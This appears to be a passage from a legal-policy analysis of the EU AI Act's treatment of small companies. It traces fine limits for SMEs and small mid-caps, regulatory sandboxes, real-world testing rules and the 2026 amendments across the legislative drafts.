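The Commission's draft told member states to consider the interests of small providers when setting penalties, but it did not give them lower maximum fines. The Council introduced separate limits for SMEs, at half the percentages that applied to larger companies. The final Act uses the same percentages for all companies, but the maximum fine for an SME is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, rather than the higher of the two.

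The Commission's draft capped fines for selling a high-risk system without the required risk management at €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. A company with 40 employees and a turnover of €8 million could therefore have been fined up to €20 million, two and a half times its turnover. The Council's limit of 2% would have reduced this maximum to €160,000. The final Act sets the limit at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for SMEs, so the company could be fined up to €240,000.

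| Breach by a company with a turnover of €8 million | Maximum in 2021 draft | Maximum in Council text, 2022 | Maximum in final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €30 million | €240,000 | €560,000 |
| Breach of a provider's main duties | €20 million | €160,000 | €240,000 |
| Incorrect information to an authority | €10 million | €80,000 | €80,000 |

Authorities would probably not have imposed the 2021 draft's maximum fines on a company of this size, because penalties had to be proportionate. But a fixed limit gives a small company and its investors more certainty than a requirement that fines be proportionate. The final limits are higher than the Council's for two of the three kinds of breach, but they keep most of the relief.

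### Companies that outgrow the SME class

Because the rules relied on size classes, a company's maximum fine could rise sharply as it grew. A company with a turnover of €60 million faced a maximum fine of €1.8 million for breaching a provider's duties if it still counted as an SME. Once it had 250 employees, it lost that status and the limit rose to €15 million, even if its turnover had not changed.

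The 2026 amending regulation extends some of the relief to small mid-cap companies, which are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial ceiling. In the recitals, the European Union explains that these companies tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative difficulties. It wants to ease the transition for companies that would otherwise come under the rules for large enterprises.

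Small mid-caps may now use the simplified form for technical documentation. They and SMEs also get priority access to any sandbox the AI Office sets up at EU level. The regulation names both groups in the rule that quality management must be proportionate to the provider's size, but this changes little because the rule already applied to all providers.

The legislators did not extend all the relief to small mid-caps. They left Article 62 unchanged, so small mid-caps have no right to lower assessment fees or priority access to national sandboxes. They opened the simplified quality management in Article 63 to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, but not to small mid-caps. Such an SME with 200 employees can now use a weaker form of a concession that the Council of the EU designed in 2022 for firms with fewer than 10. In the compromise text of May 2026, the Council stated that the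 aim was to make compliance easier for more innovators.

Small mid-caps also get the lower of the two limits on fines, except for prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties falls from €15 million to €3 million. If the same company uses a prohibited system, it can still be fined up to €35 million.

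## Regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing

A company often cannot tell whether a system meets the high-risk requirements until it has tested it. The Commission's 2021 draft therefore provided for regulatory sandboxes, but with little detail about how they would work. In 2022 the Council described in more detail how a company would go through a sandbox. It also added rules for testing on real people outside sandboxes, which the Commission had not proposed.

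### From application to exit report

Under Article 53 of the general approach (Council of the European Union, 2022), a company could apply to a national authority's sandbox alone or with a partner. For example, a company developing software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first, a use listed in Annex III, could apply with an ambulance service. The authority would select participants under common principles that the Commission was to set in implementing acts.

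The company and the authority would then agree on a plan. The Council left the plan's contents to the implementing acts, but an earlier French draft, which it circulated on 7 March 2022, shows what governments had in mind. Under that draft, the plan had to describe the system and its purpose, the legal questions on which the company wanted guidance, how it would manage risks and the milestones it had to reach before leaving the sandbox. France also proposed a two-year limit, extendable once by a year. The general approach only required the period to suit the project's complexity and scale.

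During this time the company would develop, train and test its software under the authority's supervision. If it wanted to try the software on live calls, it would first have to agree with the authority on specific safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority would write an exit report on the company's activities, results and lessons. The company could also ask for written proof of what it had successfully completed. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies "could" take both documents into account but would not have to. The ambulance company in our example would assess its own system, so the report would mainly help if an authority later checked the product. The final Act requires authorities and notified bodies to take the documents positively into account and use them to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

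The Commission and the AI Board could read an exit report only if the participants agreed, and publication required the explicit agreement of both the company and the authority. This protects trade secrets, but companies whose projects failed have little reason to agree, and their reports may be the most instructive. Authorities also had to publish annual reports with good practices and lessons learnt, which partly makes up for any withheld exit reports.

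### Fines and damages

Under the Council's text, sandbox participants who kept to the sandbox plan and its conditions and followed the authority's guidance in good faith would not face administrative fines. The exemption covered breaches of the AI Act and of any other EU or national law relating to the supervised system. The French draft had ruled out all "administrative enforcement action". Read literally, that would have stopped an authority from ordering a company to fix a dangerous system, although the same paragraph preserved the authority's corrective powers. The Council removed the contradiction by limiting the protection to fines.

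The final Act narrows the protection again. The protection covers fines under the AI Act, but it covers fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance. A company that handles personal data therefore has good reason to involve the data protection authority.

Participants remain liable for damage under the ordinary liability rules. If the ambulance software ranked a heart attack too low and the patient suffered lasting harm, the patient could still sue. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this may deter developers from joining. It may, but removing liability would be worse, because patients would bear the cost of an experiment from which the company hopes to profit. The state can choose not to impose a fine, which is a public penalty, but compensation belongs to the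 injured person.

### Reusing personal data

The ambulance company would probably want to train its software on records of past calls. Data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a purpose other than the original one. Article 54 of the Council's text allowed such reuse inside a sandbox if the project served a substantial public interest in certain areas, including health, the environment and public services. Between March and December 2022 the Council added energy, transport and cybersecurity to the list. Both private companies and public bodies could use the rule.

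The participants had to meet all of these conditions, among others:

- They need the data to meet a high-risk requirement, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.
- They keep the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
- They watch for high risks to the people concerned and can stop the processing if necessary.
- They delete the data when they leave the sandbox or when the retention period ends.
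- The authority's website carries a short summary of the project, except for sensitive police, border and asylum data.

The Council also required police projects to have a specific EU or national law as their legal basis, so Article 54 alone would not have given developers access to police files.

The Council weakened one safeguard by replacing the Commission's rule that processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to measures or decisions affecting the people whose data the participants used. The Council's text said only that data protection rights continued to apply. Article 59 of the final Act contains both the rule and the statement. An ambulance company, for example, can therefore learn from old calls, but nobody may use its sandbox work to decide how to treat a particular frequent caller.

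### From an option to a duty

The biggest change in the negotiations was that sandboxes became mandatory. The Council's text said that national authorities "may" establish them, so a government with little money or interest could have done nothing. The Parliament wanted at least one in every member state, and the final Act follows it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, a law firm's copy of the 2024 provision, gives the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Countries can run a sandbox together, or join an existing one if this gives their companies equivalent coverage.

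Article 58 also gives applicants some guarantees, according to an annotated copy of the law (*Article 58*) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Authorities must decide on an application within three months, and participation must have the same legal effects across the EU. SMEs do not pay, apart from exceptional costs.

EU-wide recognition makes a sandbox more useful, but it could also encourage companies to look for the most lenient authority. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, warns that some national authorities may receive more resources than others and that providers might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. Common rules would reduce this risk. The Commission published a draft implementing act in December 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) was still commenting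 on it in March. National authorities therefore had to design their sandboxes and recruit staff without knowing the final rules.

### Testing outside a sandbox

France's draft of March 2022 added Article 54a, which let a company test an Annex III system in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. Such a test did not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided the company met all the conditions, so a company could use a test to find out whether its system complied with the Act.

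The Council's general approach kept real-world testing. A company had to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in each country where it wanted to test, and could begin if the authority did not object within 30 days. It also had to register the test in an EU database. The test could last only as long as necessary, up to 12 months. Qualified people had to oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. In a test of recruitment software, for example, the employer would need a way to reconsider an applicant whom the software had wrongly rejected.

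Under Article 54b, the people on whom the company tested its system had to give informed consent beforehand. The company had to explain the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it might cause, how to ask for an output to be reversed, and the right to refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. If a serious incident occurred, the company had to report it and either reduce the risk at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. As in a sandbox, the company remained liable for damage.

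The Council relaxed several of France's conditions before December:

- France wanted to exclude vulnerable people unless the test was essential for them and other methods could not produce comparable data. The Council only required companies to protect them appropriately.
- The Council deleted a duty to design tests so that they caused as little inconvenience as possible.
- Tests in policing, migration, border control and critical infrastructure no longer needed an entry in the EU database.
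- Police tests could go ahead without consent in some cases.

Most of these conditions still apply to a company that joins a sandbox. Under Article 76 of the final Act, market surveillance authorities must check that a real-world test inside a sandbox complies with Article 60, the successor to Article 54a. They may waive the time limit and the condition on vulnerable people, as France's draft had proposed, but not informed consent. The ambulance company must therefore still ask callers for consent in a sandbox, even though asking could take valuable time in an emergency.

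### From non-objection to approval

The Parliament's position contained no equivalent of Articles 54a and 54b. In a note that the Council of the EU issued on 17 October 2023, Spain's presidency offered extra safeguards to win the Parliament's agreement. The final Act includes most of these safeguards, with some changes.

| Subject | Council text, 2022 | Compromise of October 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
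|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the authority | May object within 30 days | Must approve; silence for 45 days counts as approval | Must approve; silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not allow tacit approval |
| Maximum length | 12 months | 6 months, plus 6 after notice and an explanation | Same as the 2023 compromise |
| Data of people who withdraw | Company may keep using data it already has | People may demand immediate and permanent deletion | Same as the 2023 compromise |
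| Inspections | No specific power in Article 54a | Authorities may demand information and inspect without warning, remotely or on site | Same as the 2023 compromise |
| Police, migration and border tests | No registration | Registration in a non-public part of the database | Same as the 2023 compromise |
| Outputs | Reversible or possible to disregard | Reversible and possible to disregard | Same as the 2023 compromise |
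| Police tests without consent | No negative effect on the person | No negative effect, with a detailed analysis in the testing plan | No negative effect, and deletion of the data after the test |

The move from non-objection to approval matters most in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, because companies there must wait for an answer. Elsewhere, a company can start testing after 30 days if the authority does not respond, as under the Council's text. The new six-month limit is also modest, since a company can test for another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs the extra time.

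Under the Council's text, a job applicant could leave a test but could not use Article 54a to make the company delete data it had already collected. An authority that can carry out unannounced inspections does not have to rely on the company's own account of the test.

### Police tests without consent

The police exception applies when asking for consent would prevent the test. For instance, officers testing software that searches video footage for suspects could not realistically ask every passer-by. To protect people who have not consented, the Council required that neither the test nor its outcome have a negative effect on them.

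This condition is strict if authorities take it seriously. Police could not stop or question someone because an experimental system had flagged them. They would have to run the system alongside their normal work and compare the results without acting on them, or use it only in ways that could not harm anyone.

The condition is hard to enforce. Consent lets people decide whether to take part, as well as helping to prevent harm. Someone who does not know about a test cannot withdraw from it, challenge an output or report a negative effect. The public cannot look up police tests in the database either. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether market surveillance authorities use their power to inspect these tests.

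Spain's proposal would have made the authorities' work easier by requiring a detailed analysis of why the test would not harm anyone. Article 60 of the final Act omits this requirement, although the Commission could still include it when it specifies the contents of testing plans. The duty to delete the data afterwards is a useful addition, but it may remove evidence a person would need to show that the test harmed them.

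The exception covers law enforcement but not migration or asylum as such, so an asylum authority must ask applicants for consent. Article 61 of the final Act, like the earlier Article 54b, requires this consent to be freely given, but applicants may find it hard to refuse the authority that decides their application.

### The 2026 changes

The 2026 amending regulation gave member states an extra year to open their sandboxes. The Council's mandate of March 2026 would have moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. According to a Council note of 17 April, the Parliament opposed such a long extension because it wanted sandboxes to be available well before then. The two sides settled on 2 August 2027 (FPF, 2026).

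The Parliament had the better argument, since a sandbox is most useful to a company that still has time to change its product. Even under the compromise, a company will have only one month of supervised work before the rules apply if the sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the decision on its application takes the full three months.

The regulation also allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level. The Commission proposed starting it in 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The agreed text, which the Council of the EU published in May 2026, says only that the AI Office "may" establish one. The Council's 2022 text used similar wording for national authorities. The EU sandbox is open to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A start-up that builds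 a product on another company's model will normally have to use a national sandbox. Small companies get priority at EU level, but few are likely to have a system that qualifies.

For projects that include real-world testing, companies and authorities can now combine the sandbox and testing plans in one document. The legislators also extended Article 60, which had covered only Annex III systems, to regulated products that fall directly under the Act's high-risk rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

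Vehicles and aircraft needed a separate rule because their own safety laws will contain the AI requirements. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow companies to test AI in such products on public roads or in other real settings. A member state must first adopt a framework, alone or with others, and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the responsible authority must agree on a testing plan, so silence does not count as approval. Authorities must also remove practical obstacles, including those that keep companies from using public infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* reproduces the details.

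Article 60a keeps most of the conditions in Article 60, including informed consent and the time limit, but omits registration in the EU database and the requirement that outputs be reversible. The second omission makes sense because some outputs, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be reversed. Consent is harder to apply because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test, which clearly includes a passenger in an experimental car but perhaps not a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. If not, pedestrians would have to rely on the general duty to ensure a high level of protection, vehicle safety law and liability after an accident.

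Companies can use these options before the high-risk rules apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new testing provisions became applicable.

### How many sandboxes operate

In the most recent count, from May 2026, The Regulatory Review reported that one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox. In August 2025, the researcher Deirdre Ahern, whom Marcelin cites, had also found only one running, in Spain. Five other countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not yet communicated any.

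The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (May 2025) also describes Denmark's sandbox as operational. The sources may differ on whether a national AI scheme counts before it meets all the requirements of Article 57. Either way, very few sandboxes were operational shortly before the original deadline, and some countries may have opened sandboxes since.

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December of that year, the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on this experience, which can also help companies that did not take part.

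Supporters of sandboxes often cite the one Britain's financial regulator runs for financial technology companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that completed testing there received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the average wait for market authorisation fell by 40%. The investment figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regulator selects the participants and may pick companies that would have attracted more money anyway. It also does not measure whether their products were safer.

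On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a recommendation for regulatory sandboxes in all sectors. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation sets minimum elements for a common framework and calls on governments to limit paperwork. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that the Commission's proposal for the recommendation, though not binding, could help simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation covers sandboxes in which authorities temporarily exempt companies from particular legal requirements. The AI Act offers participants in its sandboxes guidance and protection from fines, but does not release them from its requirements.
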